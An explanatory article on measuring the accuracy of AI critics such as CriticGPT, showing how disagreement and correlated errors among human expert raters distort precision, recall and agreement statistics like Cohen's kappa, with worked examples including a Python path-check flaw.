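# How expert disagreement limits the measured accuracy of AI critics

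## What is an AI critic, and who decides whether the errors it reports are real?

An AI critic is a model that reports errors in a piece of work, such as a program, a proof, a scientific paper or another model's answer to a question. Its output, called a critique, may report several errors and often identifies the passage each one concerns. Researchers usually measure a critic's accuracy by asking human experts whether the errors it reports are real. This works when the experts agree, but they often don't, and then it is unclear what the accuracy figure measures.

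CriticGPT, which researchers at OpenAI built in 2024, is a typical critic. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a GPT-4-family model that takes a question and an answer and writes comments attached to quotations from the answer. The researchers built it to address a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs they rate highly. When a rater misses a bug, training rewards the buggy program as if it were correct.

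A critic can point a rater to a bug the rater missed. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated a "flawless" answer that poorly only 6% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem. Critics also report bugs that do not exist, and a trusting rater may then mark down a good answer.

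Critiques can also feed into training directly, with no person reading them. The two uses tolerate different mistakes. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a code reviewer that OpenAI put into daily use, and they argue that an automated check on a model in training may be over-sensitive, because catching many mistakes matters more there than avoiding false alarms. Programmers are less forgiving: they stop reading a noisy reviewer. For them the reviewer should report findings that maximise

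P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Applying this rule requires an estimate of how often the reviewer's findings are correct. That estimate matters because, by October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI.

### One real hole and one doubtful complaint

One of the programs that McAleese and colleagues print in full, with CriticGPT's comments, shows where the trouble starts. The task comes from a study of programmers by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*. It asks for a Python function that takes a file path and returns a File object for that file, without allowing access to anything outside the directory `/safedir`. GPT-4 wrote a solution. With shorter names, and without its comments and error handling, it comes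 to this:

```python
full_path = os.path.abspath(path)
if not full_path.startswith("/safedir"):
    raise FileAccessError
return open(full_path, "r")
```

CriticGPT made three specific complaints about the program. Each of them is a flagged error, meaning one specific claim that something is wrong.

One complaint, about the `startswith` check, is correct. The check only compares characters, so the function opens `/safedir_old/passwords.txt`, which begins with `/safedir` but lies outside the permitted directory. CodeQL's *Partial path traversal vulnerability*, a documentation page for a code-scanning tool, describes the same mistake in Java, in which a prefix that does not end in a slash also admits sibling directories. NVD's *CVE-2026-40256 Detail* (2026), an entry in a US government database of security flaws, records a real case in Weblate, a translation tool, where a check meant to confine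 access to `repo` also accepted `repo_outside`.

CriticGPT's comment also mentions symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. A link inside `/safedir` may point to a file elsewhere, and `abspath` doesn't replace the link with its target. (`realpath` does, according to the documentation of Python's *os.path*.) CriticGPT suggests `commonpath`, which compares whole directory names and would shut out `/safedir_old`, but on its own would still let the link through. The flagged error is still real, and anyone can confirm it by creating the two directories, running the function and seeing it open the wrong file.

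CriticGPT also flagged the last line for opening the file in read mode, which ignores cases where the user needs to write to it. This may or may not be an error.

There is a fair case that this is not a real error. Wang explains to beginners in *Opening and reading text files* that Python opens files for reading unless told otherwise, so the program does what most Python programmers would expect. Perry and colleagues counted a solution as correct if it successfully opened files in `/safedir`, and their criteria do not mention writing. CriticGPT's comment also warns against opening files without a specific mode, but the program specifies one. However, the task asked for a File object and did not restrict what the caller may do with it. A programmer who wanted to use the function to save files would find it useless and would call that a fault.

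A middle position is that the complaint is a nitpick, meaning that the flagged error exists but is too minor to matter for the task. OpenAI's summary of the work describes nitpicks as small, unhelpful complaints. A hallucinated error, by contrast, does not exist, as would have been the case if CriticGPT had claimed that the function never checks the path. McAleese and colleagues say that CriticGPT overstates the severity of the other issues in this program, which comes closest to the middle position, but they do not judge the read-mode complaint separately.

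Everyone agrees that the returned file can't be written to, and a test can confirm it. No test can settle whether the file should be writable, because that depends on what the person who set the task wanted. Someone has to read the task, judge its purpose and decide whether the complaint is valid. Trębacz and colleagues report that many of the "issues" an automated reviewer could raise are false alarms or come from misreading the user's intentions, so the read-mode complaint is not a rare exception.

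### Three things to score

Accuracy figures for critics can measure different things. Some measure whether a single flagged error is real, and others measure how good a whole critique is, with all its claims taken together. Many critics also give a verdict on the work, such as "this answer is wrong", which a grader can score without reading the critic's reasons.

McAleese and colleagues mostly asked their contractors about whole critiques. Contractors rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether a critique missed any clear and severe problem, whether it contained at least one nitpick or at least one fake problem (two separate questions), and how good it was overall. A critique with one fake problem among five and a critique made up entirely of fake problems would both get a "yes" on the fake-problem question. The resulting rate is useful for comparing critics, but it is not the share of flagged errors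 that are hallucinated.

A critic's verdict on the work can be right for a bad reason. Suppose a critic rejects the file-access function and gives read mode as its only reason. The verdict is correct because the function has a security hole, but the critique is nearly worthless. *Critique-RL* (2025), which describes critics that help another model revise its answers, reports the accuracy of the verdict and the quality of the critique separately. An assessment of 600 critiques found the verdict correct in 96.2% and the critique of high quality in 93.3%. All 600 had already helped to turn a wrong answer into a right one, so neither figure applies to the critics' output in general.

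When most of the work is good, a critic can also score well on its verdicts by approving everything. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports results for a model that solves mathematics problems and judges its own answers. An early version identified 98.8% of its correct answers as correct but only 11.4% of its wrong answers as wrong. About 27% of the answers were wrong, so its verdicts were right roughly 75% of the time. A critic that approved every answer would have been right about 73% of the time.

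### Precision and recall

For flagged errors, two measures do most of the work. Precision is the share of flagged errors that are real:

precision = real errors flagged / all errors flagged.

Recall is the share of real errors that the critic flagged:

recall = real errors flagged / all real errors in the work.

CriticGPT flagged three errors in the file-access program: the path check, the read mode, and how the program prints details of failures. The same critique has a precision of one third if an expert accepts only the path-check complaint, and two thirds if the expert also accepts the one about the read mode.

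Both measures matter because a critic can improve on one while getting worse on the other. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug but also more likely to contain nitpicks and hallucinated errors.

Experts who judge only the errors a critic reports can measure its precision but not its recall, because the denominator of recall includes the errors the critic missed. If the function had another fault that CriticGPT overlooked, the experts' verdicts on CriticGPT's three complaints would be the same.

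Measuring recall requires knowing about errors independently of the critic. *To Err Is Human* (2025), an analysis of published AI papers, measured precision and recall on different sets of errors. For precision, researchers examined 316 mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them (83.2%). For recall, they used 90 mistakes inserted into papers, and the checker found 60.0% of those. Its recall on the mistakes that the papers already contained is therefore unknown.

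Planted errors leave the opposite gap. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 errors planted in 10 papers and concludes that recall has become measurable but precision has not. When a critic flags something that nobody planted, it may have invented an error or found one that was already in the paper, and an expert has to decide which. Planted errors also may not resemble the ones authors make themselves.

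A third way is to compare the critic with a human reviewer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) matches the points in a model's critique against those in a critique written by people. Recall is the share of the human points that the model also made, and precision is the share of the model's points that match a human one. This treats the human list as complete, so the model's precision falls if it catches a real error that the human reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in a test built from issues that people had already identified. If their AI reviewer finds something new, the test cannot show whether the finding is correct without further human input.

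### Gold labels and agreement

To compute precision, someone has to decide whether each flagged error is real. The decision treated as correct for scoring is called the gold label, and it may come from one expert, a vote, or a discussion. Despite the name, a gold label can be wrong, which makes the critic's score wrong too.

The usual check on gold labels is to have two experts judge the same items and calculate their percentage agreement, the share of items on which they give the same verdict. This measure is simple to understand but easy to inflate. If both experts call nearly every item real, they will agree most of the time even if neither reads the items.

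Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. Then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

The numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most agreement possible beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative number.

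Suppose two raters judge 200 flagged errors. Each calls 90% of them real, and they agree on 85%.

| | Rater B: real | Rater B: not real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: real** | 165 | 15 | 180 |
| **Rater A: not real** | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| **Total** | 180 | 20 | 200 |

Two raters who handed out verdicts at random in these proportions would both say "real" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both say "not real" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance agreement is therefore 82%. The raters beat it by three percentage points out of a possible eighteen:

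κ = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17.

Despite 85% agreement, kappa is not far above zero because the two experts rarely agreed on which of the critic's reports were false, the question that matters most for a critic. The table shows that each expert rejected 20 flagged errors, but they rejected only five in common.

The same percentage agreement can go with a much higher kappa. In *To Err Is Human*, human reviewers and the AI checker each marked which of the 263 confirmed mistakes were substantive. The reviewers marked 86, the checker marked 76, and 62 were on both lists. Those counts give 86% agreement and a kappa of about 0.66. Kappa is higher here because neither side put nearly everything in one category, so chance alone would have produced only 57% agreement.

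This sensitivity to balance has drawn criticism. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* found that the effect becomes evident once more than about 60% of items belong to one category. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* points out that two raters may call most items positive because they correctly recognize that most are, and kappa gives them no credit for that skill. If 90% of a critic's reports really are sound, a kappa of 0.17 makes the experts look closer to guessing than they are. Kappa is safer to read alongside the percentage agreement and, where possible, the full table.

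Neither number shows that the experts are right. Two raters who share a misunderstanding agree perfectly.

Written criteria help raters agree. In Perry and colleagues' study, two raters graded participants' whole programs using definitions that the authors had written beforehand. On the file-access task, they reached a kappa of 0.875 for security but 0.700 for correctness, the lowest correctness figure among the study's five tasks. Where the raters disagreed, three authors met and decided by majority vote. Contractors judging free-form critiques have less guidance, and McAleese and colleagues found that they agreed less about nitpicks than about whether a critique had caught a bug known in advance.

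Two experts could disagree about the read-mode complaint. One might reject it because they think the function is for viewing files, while the other accepts it because they think the function is a general file helper. If the first expert's verdict becomes the gold label, CriticGPT has raised a false alarm, and if the second's does, it has found a real error. Either label yields a precise score, but the score depends on whose reading of the task was used, so it cannot show whether the critic was right.

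## How does expert disagreement limit a critic's measured accuracy?

Suppose every question has a right answer that the experts sometimes miss. The read-mode complaint may not fit this description, because its answer depends on what the task was for. But this simple case shows how much ordinary human mistakes can distort a score.

### The measurement ceiling

Suppose a critic judges whether each of 1,000 programs has a bug, and it is right about 900 of them. One expert supplies the gold labels and is wrong about 100 of the programs. The expert's mistakes are independent of the critic's.

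Of the 900 programs that the critic judges correctly, the expert also judges 810 correctly, so the critic's verdicts on those are counted as correct. The expert is wrong about the other 90, so the critic's correct verdicts on them are counted as mistakes. The expert also misjudges 10 of the 100 programs that the critic misjudges. Because only two verdicts are possible, the critic and the expert agree on those 10, and the critic's mistakes are counted as correct. The critic therefore scores 820 out of 1,000, or 82%, and half of its 180 apparent mistakes are actually the expert's.

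In general, if a is the critic's true accuracy and e is the label error rate (the share of gold labels that are wrong), the measured accuracy is

m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

A perfect critic has a = 1 and scores 1 − e, which is the measurement ceiling. In the example, it is 90%. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves a version of this result for any number of labels. If labelling mistakes depend only on the true answer, and the right label is still the most likely one to be given, then only a perfect classifier gets the highest expected score.

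The formula can also run backwards:

a = (m − e) / (1 − 2e).

For the critic above, (0.82 − 0.10) / 0.80 gives back 90%. Since 1978, epidemiologists have used a more general form of this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the estimator to language models that grade other models' answers.

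Another way to write the first formula is m − ½ = (1 − 2e)(a − ½). Label errors pull every score towards 50%, so critics that do better than chance look less accurate than they are, and those that do worse than chance look more accurate.

### From agreement to expert accuracy

Nobody can observe e directly without knowing the right answers. What studies can observe is how often two experts agree. If each expert is right with probability q, and their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

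A = q² + (1 − q)².

Solving for q gives q = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2. If experts agree on 75% of items, each is right about 85.4% of the time, so a perfect critic scores about 85.4% against any one of them. It scores about 94% against the majority verdict of three such experts, because the probability that at least two of the three are right is q³ + 3q²(1 − q).

| Two experts agree on | Perfect critic's score against one expert | Perfect critic's score against a majority of three |
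|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 81% |
| 75% | 85% | 94% |
| 85% | 92% | 98% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% |

Under these assumptions, a critic can agree with an expert's labels more often than the experts agree with each other, so their agreement rate is not the ceiling on its measured accuracy. A mistake by either expert can break their agreement, whereas a perfect critic loses credit only for mistakes by the one expert who supplied the labels. A critic that scores 75% here is exactly as accurate as the experts, and a more accurate critic will score higher.

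*SkillSelect-Serve* (2026), which describes a system for recommending tools to AI agents, uses the agreement between two graduate annotators as "a human ceiling". The term is fair for the score another person would get, but a critic could score higher. The gap between that person's score and the highest possible score hardly matters in this study, where the annotators' kappas were 0.965 and 0.927, but it is ten percentage points when agreement is 75%.

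Agreement can't tell us everything about the experts, even when their mistakes are independent. Two experts who are each right 14.6% of the time also agree on 75% of items, so we have to assume that the experts beat chance. We also have to assume that they are equally good. For experts with different accuracies q₁ and q₂, the relation is

2A − 1 = (2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1).

An agreement rate of 75% could come from one expert who never errs and another who is right 75% of the time. A critic's measured accuracy could then reach 100% against the first expert's labels but only 75% against the second's. The agreement rate is a ceiling only in this case, and only when the labels come from the weaker expert.

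A third expert removes the ambiguity, because three pairwise agreement rates are enough to work out three accuracies:

(2q₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1).

If experts 1 and 2 agree on 80% of items, 1 and 3 on 75%, and 2 and 3 on 70%, then their accuracies are about 93%, 85% and 79%. A perfect critic would therefore score about 14 points higher when graded against expert 1 than against expert 3.

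### How far to trust a corrected score

Suppose a critic scores 80% on 400 items labelled by one expert, and experts agree 75% of the time. Correcting for that disagreement puts the critic's true accuracy at about 92%. I would report that estimate only with a wide margin of error, because the sampling error alone is larger than it looks.

The 80% has a margin of error of about ±4 points, and dividing by 1 − 2e widens it to about ±5.5. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates degrade sharply as the labeller gets worse. The variance grows as 1/J², where J equals 1 − 2e when the labeller is equally reliable on both kinds of item. The variance is roughly twice what it would be with an error-free labeller at a label error rate of 15%, and 25 times as large at 40%.

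The label error rate is uncertain too. If the 75% agreement comes from 100 items that two experts both judged, its margin of error spans about 67% to 83%, which corresponds to label error rates between 21% and 9%. With a label error rate of 10%, the critic's true accuracy would be 87.5%. With 20%, it would be 100%, and any higher rate would put the estimate above 100%. An estimate above 100% means that the error rate is wrong, the sample was unrepresentative by chance, or the mistakes were not independent.

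In medicine, Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, estimated the accuracy of the doctors who interpret a test from their kappa, and then corrected the test's measured accuracy. They applied this method to recordings of brain activity from emergency patients. Specialists read the recordings once with the patient's medical information and again without it, and the first reading served as the reference. If the recordings behind the reference were a perfect guide to the patient's condition, the reading without this information had a specificity of 64%, meaning that it correctly cleared 64% of normal patients. With the same data, the estimate rose to 81% under the least favourable assumptions about the reference that they tabulated.

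### Three or more labels

Experts who judge a flagged error may have more than two options, such as "real", "nitpick" and "hallucinated". Two experts can then both be wrong and still disagree. *DiPietro-Hazari Kappa* (2022) calculates the chance that two annotators coincide on a wrong label by squaring the probability of each wrong label and adding the squares. If an expert's mistakes fall evenly on the K − 1 wrong labels, each has probability (1 − q)/(K − 1), and the agreement rate becomes

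A = q² + (1 − q)²/(K − 1).

An agreement rate of 75% implies that each expert is right 85.4% of the time with two labels, 86.0% with three, and 86.6% with a very large number. The number of labels matters more when agreement is low. If experts agree on half of all items, each does no better than chance with two labels but is right two thirds of the time with three.

Mistakes rarely spread evenly, though. An expert who misjudges a real error will probably call it a nitpick rather than a hallucination. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a different task, where an independent labeller disagreed with the gold labels on 33 multiple-choice items. In 18 of those cases (55%), the labeller picked the one wrong option that the researchers had paired with the right one as easily confused. Random choice among the wrong options would have done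 so about 27% of the time. When mistakes cluster like this, experts agree on wrong labels more often, so a given agreement rate implies less accurate experts. If all the mistakes go to a single wrong label, the two-label formula applies again.

### Telling two critics apart

A low ceiling would be harmless if it lowered every critic's score by the same amount. It doesn't, because the gap between critics shrinks as well:

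m₁ − m₂ = (1 − 2e)(a₁ − a₂).

*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) derives the same result for any two classifiers that give yes-or-no answers. If experts agree with each other 75% of the time, critics with true accuracies of 95% and 85% score about 82% and 75% against a single expert's labels, which shrinks the gap between them from ten points to about seven.

Detecting the smaller gap takes more data. With perfect labels and a separate sample for each critic, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level requires about 140 items per critic. With the single-expert labels, it requires about 530, nearly four times as many. The narrower gap roughly doubles the number needed, and the rest of the increase arises because scores nearer 50% vary more from sample to sample.

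Comparing two critics takes far fewer items when both judge the same ones. If they give the same verdict on a program, a wrong label changes both scores equally and doesn't affect the comparison. If the critics make mistakes independently, about 280 shared items are enough, twice the number needed with perfect labels.

Asking three experts about each item and scoring against the majority widens the gap from 7.1 points to 8.8, so about 180 items suffice, but these require about 530 expert verdicts instead of 280. Dorner and Hardt prove that, for a large enough budget, the best way to find the better of two classifiers is to collect one label per item and use more items. A numerical search over nearly five billion combinations of settings also consistently favoured single labels.

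The simplest argument for labelling more items, rather than collecting three labels per item, compares how much each helps. Using three times as many items makes a comparison between two critics √3, or about 1.73, times as precise. Taking the majority of three labels widens the expected gap between them by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q), which never exceeds 1.5. The argument can fail if new items are expensive to obtain, or if labelling mistakes systematically favour the worse critic. It also applies only to finding out which critic is better, because adding items does not raise the 85% ceiling on a critic's measured accuracy.

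### The version for precision

When experts judge only the errors that a critic flagged, they may be better at recognising real errors than at rejecting false ones. Let π be the critic's true precision, s the chance that an expert accepts a real error, and c the chance that an expert rejects a false one. Then

observed precision = πs + (1 − π)(1 − c).

The first term covers real errors that the expert accepts, and the second covers false alarms that the expert accepts by mistake. A critic that never raises a false alarm scores s, and one that raises only false alarms scores 1 − c, which may be well above zero.

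Noisy expert labels can make a critic look better or worse than it is. Suppose experts accept 90% of real errors but also accept 30% of false ones, perhaps because a confident explanation persuades them. A critic with a true precision of 95% would appear to have 87%, while one with a true precision of 50% would appear to have 60%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works through the same error rates for a language model that grades answers, and finds that the score is too high when the true value is below 75% and too low when it is above.

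The correction for unequal error rates is

π = (observed precision − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1).

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a correction of this form in a study with 45 expert scientists. A language model classified whether pairs of review comments made the same criticism, with a sensitivity (the counterpart of s) of 87.1% and a specificity (the counterpart of c) of 96.8%. At those rates, the correction leaves an observed share of 20% at 20% but lowers an observed 5% to about 2%. The study's main conclusions held after the correction.

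Agreement between experts is a poor substitute for knowing s and c. The previous section's example had two raters who judged 200 flagged errors, each accepted 90%, and agreed on 85%. Very different situations produce exactly that table on average:

| True precision | Chance of accepting a real error (s) | Chance of rejecting a false one (c) |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 92% | 92% |
| 90% | 94% | 47% |
| 80% | 96% | 34% |

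In the top row, the critic is almost always right and the raters are careful. In the bottom row, a fifth of the critic's reports are false, and the raters accept most of them. The observed precision is 90% in both rows. To tell these cases apart, researchers need some reports they already know to be false, so they can measure how often raters reject them.

Measured recall can fall even more, especially when errors are rare. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated a classifier that correctly labels 80% of positive cases and 80% of negative ones, and compared it with references of varying quality. Suppose a critic with the same accuracy checks 1,000 programs, of which 100 have bugs, and the expert labels are wrong for 10% of each kind. The experts label 90 buggy programs and 90 sound ones as buggy. The critic flags 72 of those buggy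 programs and 18 of those sound ones, so it appears to have found 90 of 180 bugs. Its measured recall is 50%, although its true recall is 80%.

### When experts share a mistake

All of these calculations assume that experts err independently. This is hard to believe without evidence, because experts often have the same training and read the same misleading code.

Suppose 5% of programs contain a trap that fools every expert, the experts err independently on the rest, and their overall agreement is still 75%. The formula would put the ceiling at 85% against one expert, but the true ceiling is 80%, because the experts' agreement on the traps makes them look more accurate than they are. Against a majority of three, the true ceiling is 89%, not the formula's 94%. Adding more experts doesn't correct the errors on the traps, because every expert gets those programs wrong.

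Difficulty has a similar effect even when no item is designed to mislead. If some items are hard for everyone, labellers tend to get the same ones wrong. Dorner and Hardt mention the extreme case in which labellers are always right about some items and always wrong about others. Majority voting then does not improve accuracy. The labellers would also agree on every item, but their agreement would not show how often they were right.

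*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures shared mistakes among nine AI judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1% of the total), but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the panel provided about as much information as 2.18 independent judges. Human experts' errors may be less correlated. Some of the 51 gold labels may also have been wrong and the judges right, which is a problem for any study that counts unanimous disagreement with the labels as error.

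### When the critic shares it too

A critic that makes the same mistakes as its labellers gets credit for them. If j is the share of items on which the critic and the gold label are both wrong, then for yes-or-no verdicts

m = a − e + 2j,

whether or not the mistakes are independent. Consider a critic with 90% true accuracy, scored against an expert who is wrong 14.6% of the time. If every one of the critic's mistakes is also the expert's, j is 10% and the critic scores about 95%. A perfect critic scores 85% against the same labels. The worse critic wins by ten points, and nothing in the scores reveals that anything is wrong.

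*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which a new test detects 80% of typhoid cases and the reference test detects only 50%. If the two tests err independently, the new test finds 80% of the cases that the reference test found. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients, it finds 96% of them. The same could happen when researchers measure a critic's recall against a list of bugs that human reviewers noticed. If the critic and the reviewers both tend to find the conspicuous bugs, the critic's measured recall will be higher than its recall on all bugs.

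In one of Foody's simulations, a classifier no better than a coin toss scored fairly high because the reference had a 30% error rate and its errors were correlated with the classifier's. If the classifier made all of the reference's mistakes, the formula above would give it a score of 80%.

*Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* suggests that independence may be a reasonable assumption when the test and the reference work by different mechanisms. A critic and an expert who read the same code don't clearly meet that condition, because both may trust a misleading function name. The assumption is even more doubtful when the critic was trained on verdicts from the same group of experts who later score it.

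There is little direct evidence here about the size of the effect. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* describes a classifier whose training labels and gold labels came from the same source. It scored 90.2% against those gold labels and 89.6% against an independent labeller's on a set of 224 items, and 95.3% and 94.3% on a set of 106. The scores were higher against the gold labels, as expected, but only by about one item in each set. The two sets of labels also agreed on at least 97% of items, which left little room for a larger difference.

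### Apparent agreement between automatic and human judges

Many researchers skip gold labels and ask whether an automatic judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Correlation* that human uncertainty can make this comparison badly misleading.

One simulation included two simulated human labellers and a third labeller that chose at random. When the humans disagreed on many items, the random labeller could appear to agree with the human labels better than the humans agreed with each other. Its lack of skill became obvious as the share of items with consistent human labels rose. With yes-or-no labels, when two people disagree on an item, a third label must match one of them. If people disagree on 60% of items, they agree with each other 40% of the time, while a coin flip would match each person's label 50% of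 the time.

The same thing happened with real data. Elangovan and colleagues used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by five people, who judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They compared these labels with verdicts from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet using Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to kappa that can handle more than two raters.

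| Items in one part of MNLI | Human–human alpha | Alpha between human majority and model majority |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed (58% of items) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed (25%) | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Less agreement (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Across all items, the model seems to match people slightly better than they match each other, but it falls well short of their agreement on the items where they were unanimous.

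Part of that shortfall comes from selecting unanimous items, which guarantees perfect human agreement. A sixth person would surely have disagreed with some of the labels. The overall comparison isn't quite fair either, because it compares agreement between individual people with agreement between two majorities, which are less noisy. It is more informative that the model differed from the unanimous human label on 11% of those items. Five people with independent errors would rarely all be wrong in the same way, so most of those differences are probably mistakes by the model that were not visible in the overall alpha.

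Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of human agreement. This would show whether a critic fails on errors that experts find clear or only on those they disagree about. But results on unanimous items can't stand in for the rest, because those items tend to be easier. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five annotators agreed on only about 25% of items, and an automatic judge performed much better on items with more human agreement. The classifier in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* was marked wrong on 12.2% of the items where the two labellings matched and on 39.9% of those where they differed. Some of the 39.9% must come from label errors, but the scores alone cannot show how much.

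## How often do experts agree about errors reported in code?

Published agreement figures for code review run from 48% raw agreement to a Cohen's kappa of 0.87. The studies used different people, which explains some of the gap, but the different questions those people were asked probably explain more. People agree well when they check a critique against a bug that someone has already described, but much less when they have to decide for themselves whether a flagged error is real or matters.

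### Contractors and CriticGPT

The CriticGPT study from 2024 is useful history because it asked the same people several questions about the same critiques. McAleese and colleagues drew their raters from the contractors who produced training data for ChatGPT. These contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python. When they wrote critiques themselves, they spent a median of about fifty minutes on each and could run the code and consult manuals. Even so, some lacked knowledge that a task required, such as familiarity with a particular Python library. Specialists in the relevant code might agree more often.

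In each rating task, a contractor saw four critiques of the same program side by side, without knowing who or what had written them. The contractor answered the questions about missed problems, nitpicks, fake problems and overall quality, and also rated whether each critique had caught the reference bug, an error that someone had inserted or found beforehand. The form described that bug. Contractors also explained their ratings, and more experienced reviewers checked a sample of the tasks (a median of 14% per contractor).

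Raters agreed clearly more on whether a critique had caught the reference bug than on whether it contained nitpicks or was comprehensive. This is expected because they can mostly answer the reference-bug question by comparing the critique with a description of the bug. If the description says that a path check lets in `/safedir_old`, the rater only has to see whether the critique mentions this, not work out whether the check is faulty. High agreement on this question is therefore weak evidence of how much raters would agree about errors that nobody has described beforehand.

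The question about fake problems can be much harder. McAleese and colleagues print an encryption program about which CriticGPT made two specific complaints. They note that at least one is hallucinated but don't say which. One complaint is that the program discards the authentication tag, a value that lets the recipient detect tampering, and the code does discard it. The other is that an imported library's name may clash with an older, insecure one's. To judge this complaint, a rater has to know how both libraries are named and installed. A rater who doesn't know could reasonably call it a fake problem, a nitpick or a fair warning.

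Contractors also often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall. The researchers measured this by checking whether two contractors who had rated the same pair of critiques preferred the same one, with ties broken at random. The random tie-breaking makes agreement look somewhat lower than it was, because two contractors who both find the critiques equally good have agreed but are assigned the same preference only half the time.

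Contractors disagreed especially often about poorly rated answers from ChatGPT's training data, which came without a carefully written bug description. They agreed much more often about programs with inserted bugs, where they had such a description. McAleese and colleagues credit the description, which surely helped, but the severity of the bugs may have helped too. Inserted bugs were more severe on average than the ones contractors had caught in ChatGPT's ordinary output, and a severe bug makes it easier to see which critique is better.

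### What the disagreement did to ratings and training

Much of the training data came from contractors who had just inserted a bug and then compared three model-written critiques with a fourth made from their own description of it. They typically rated their own critique higher than independent raters did, although they occasionally judged a model's critique more helpful. Hiding the author's name does little to prevent this bias, since people recognise what they have just written. For the evaluation, the researchers made sure no contractor rated their own critique.

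The researchers also trained critics using only comparisons on unmodified code, with no inserted bugs. These critics were far worse at catching both inserted and naturally occurring bugs in an automated evaluation that used GPT-4 in place of human raters. McAleese and colleagues suspect that low agreement between contractors was the cause. Training relied on a reward model, which learns to predict the contractors' ratings, and inconsistent ratings are harder to learn from. If they are right, disagreement makes critics worse as well as harder to measure. But the experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because many unmodified answers contain no severe bug, and comparisons of their critiques may teach a critic less even when the raters agree perfectly.

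The study's best-known figures on human error are the shares of "flawless" ChatGPT answers that contractors marked down on a second look: 24% with a critique and 6% without. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and this selection alone could produce the gap, so the figures don't show that critiques quadrupled the number of errors people found.

Suppose a second contractor, working alone, would downgrade 6 of every 100 "flawless" answers, and CriticGPT reports problems in 25 of the 100, including those 6. Contractors who reviewed only the 25 would downgrade 24% of them even without reading the critiques. CriticGPT would have usefully picked out the right answers to recheck, but its explanations would have added nothing. If it had reported problems in nearly every answer, selection could explain very little of the gap. To separate the two effects, a second contractor would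 have to rate the same flagged answers without the critiques.

The figures also don't show who was right, since some contractors may have accepted a reported error that wasn't real. Most of the answers didn't involve code, so the 24% and 6% are weak evidence about how often people miss or dispute errors in programs.

### Three experts and 60 review comments

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how often experts agree about a critic's ordinary output. Three developers (two software engineers and a technical director) independently labelled 60 comments by an AI reviewer built on GPT-5.2. The comments were on pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) from open-source Python projects. Each pull request had introduced a bug that someone later fixed.

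The experts chose among three labels for each comment: Bug Hit if it identifies the known bug, Valid Suggestion if it makes a fair point about something else, and Noise if it is wrong, irrelevant or impossible to act on.

One of the comments, on the web framework Django, warned that some of the new code would crash on versions of Python older than 2.7, if the project still supported any. The comment is labeled Noise in the published example. Because of the condition, the warning isn't exactly false, but it is useless if Django had already dropped those versions. An experienced Python developer who doesn't work on Django might not know whether it had.

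Depending on the pair, two experts gave the same label to between 48% and 75% of the comments. With 60 comments, the margin of error spans about 36% to 61% for the lowest rate and about 63% to 84% for the highest.

The three-label formula from the previous section converts agreement of 48% into an accuracy of about 65% for each expert, and agreement of 75% into about 86%. A perfect critic scored against one of these experts would get the same percentages. But the formula assumes that the two experts in a pair are equally accurate, which can't be true of every pair here. Any two pairs drawn from three people share a member, and the formula would give that person an accuracy of about 65% in one pair and 86% in the other.

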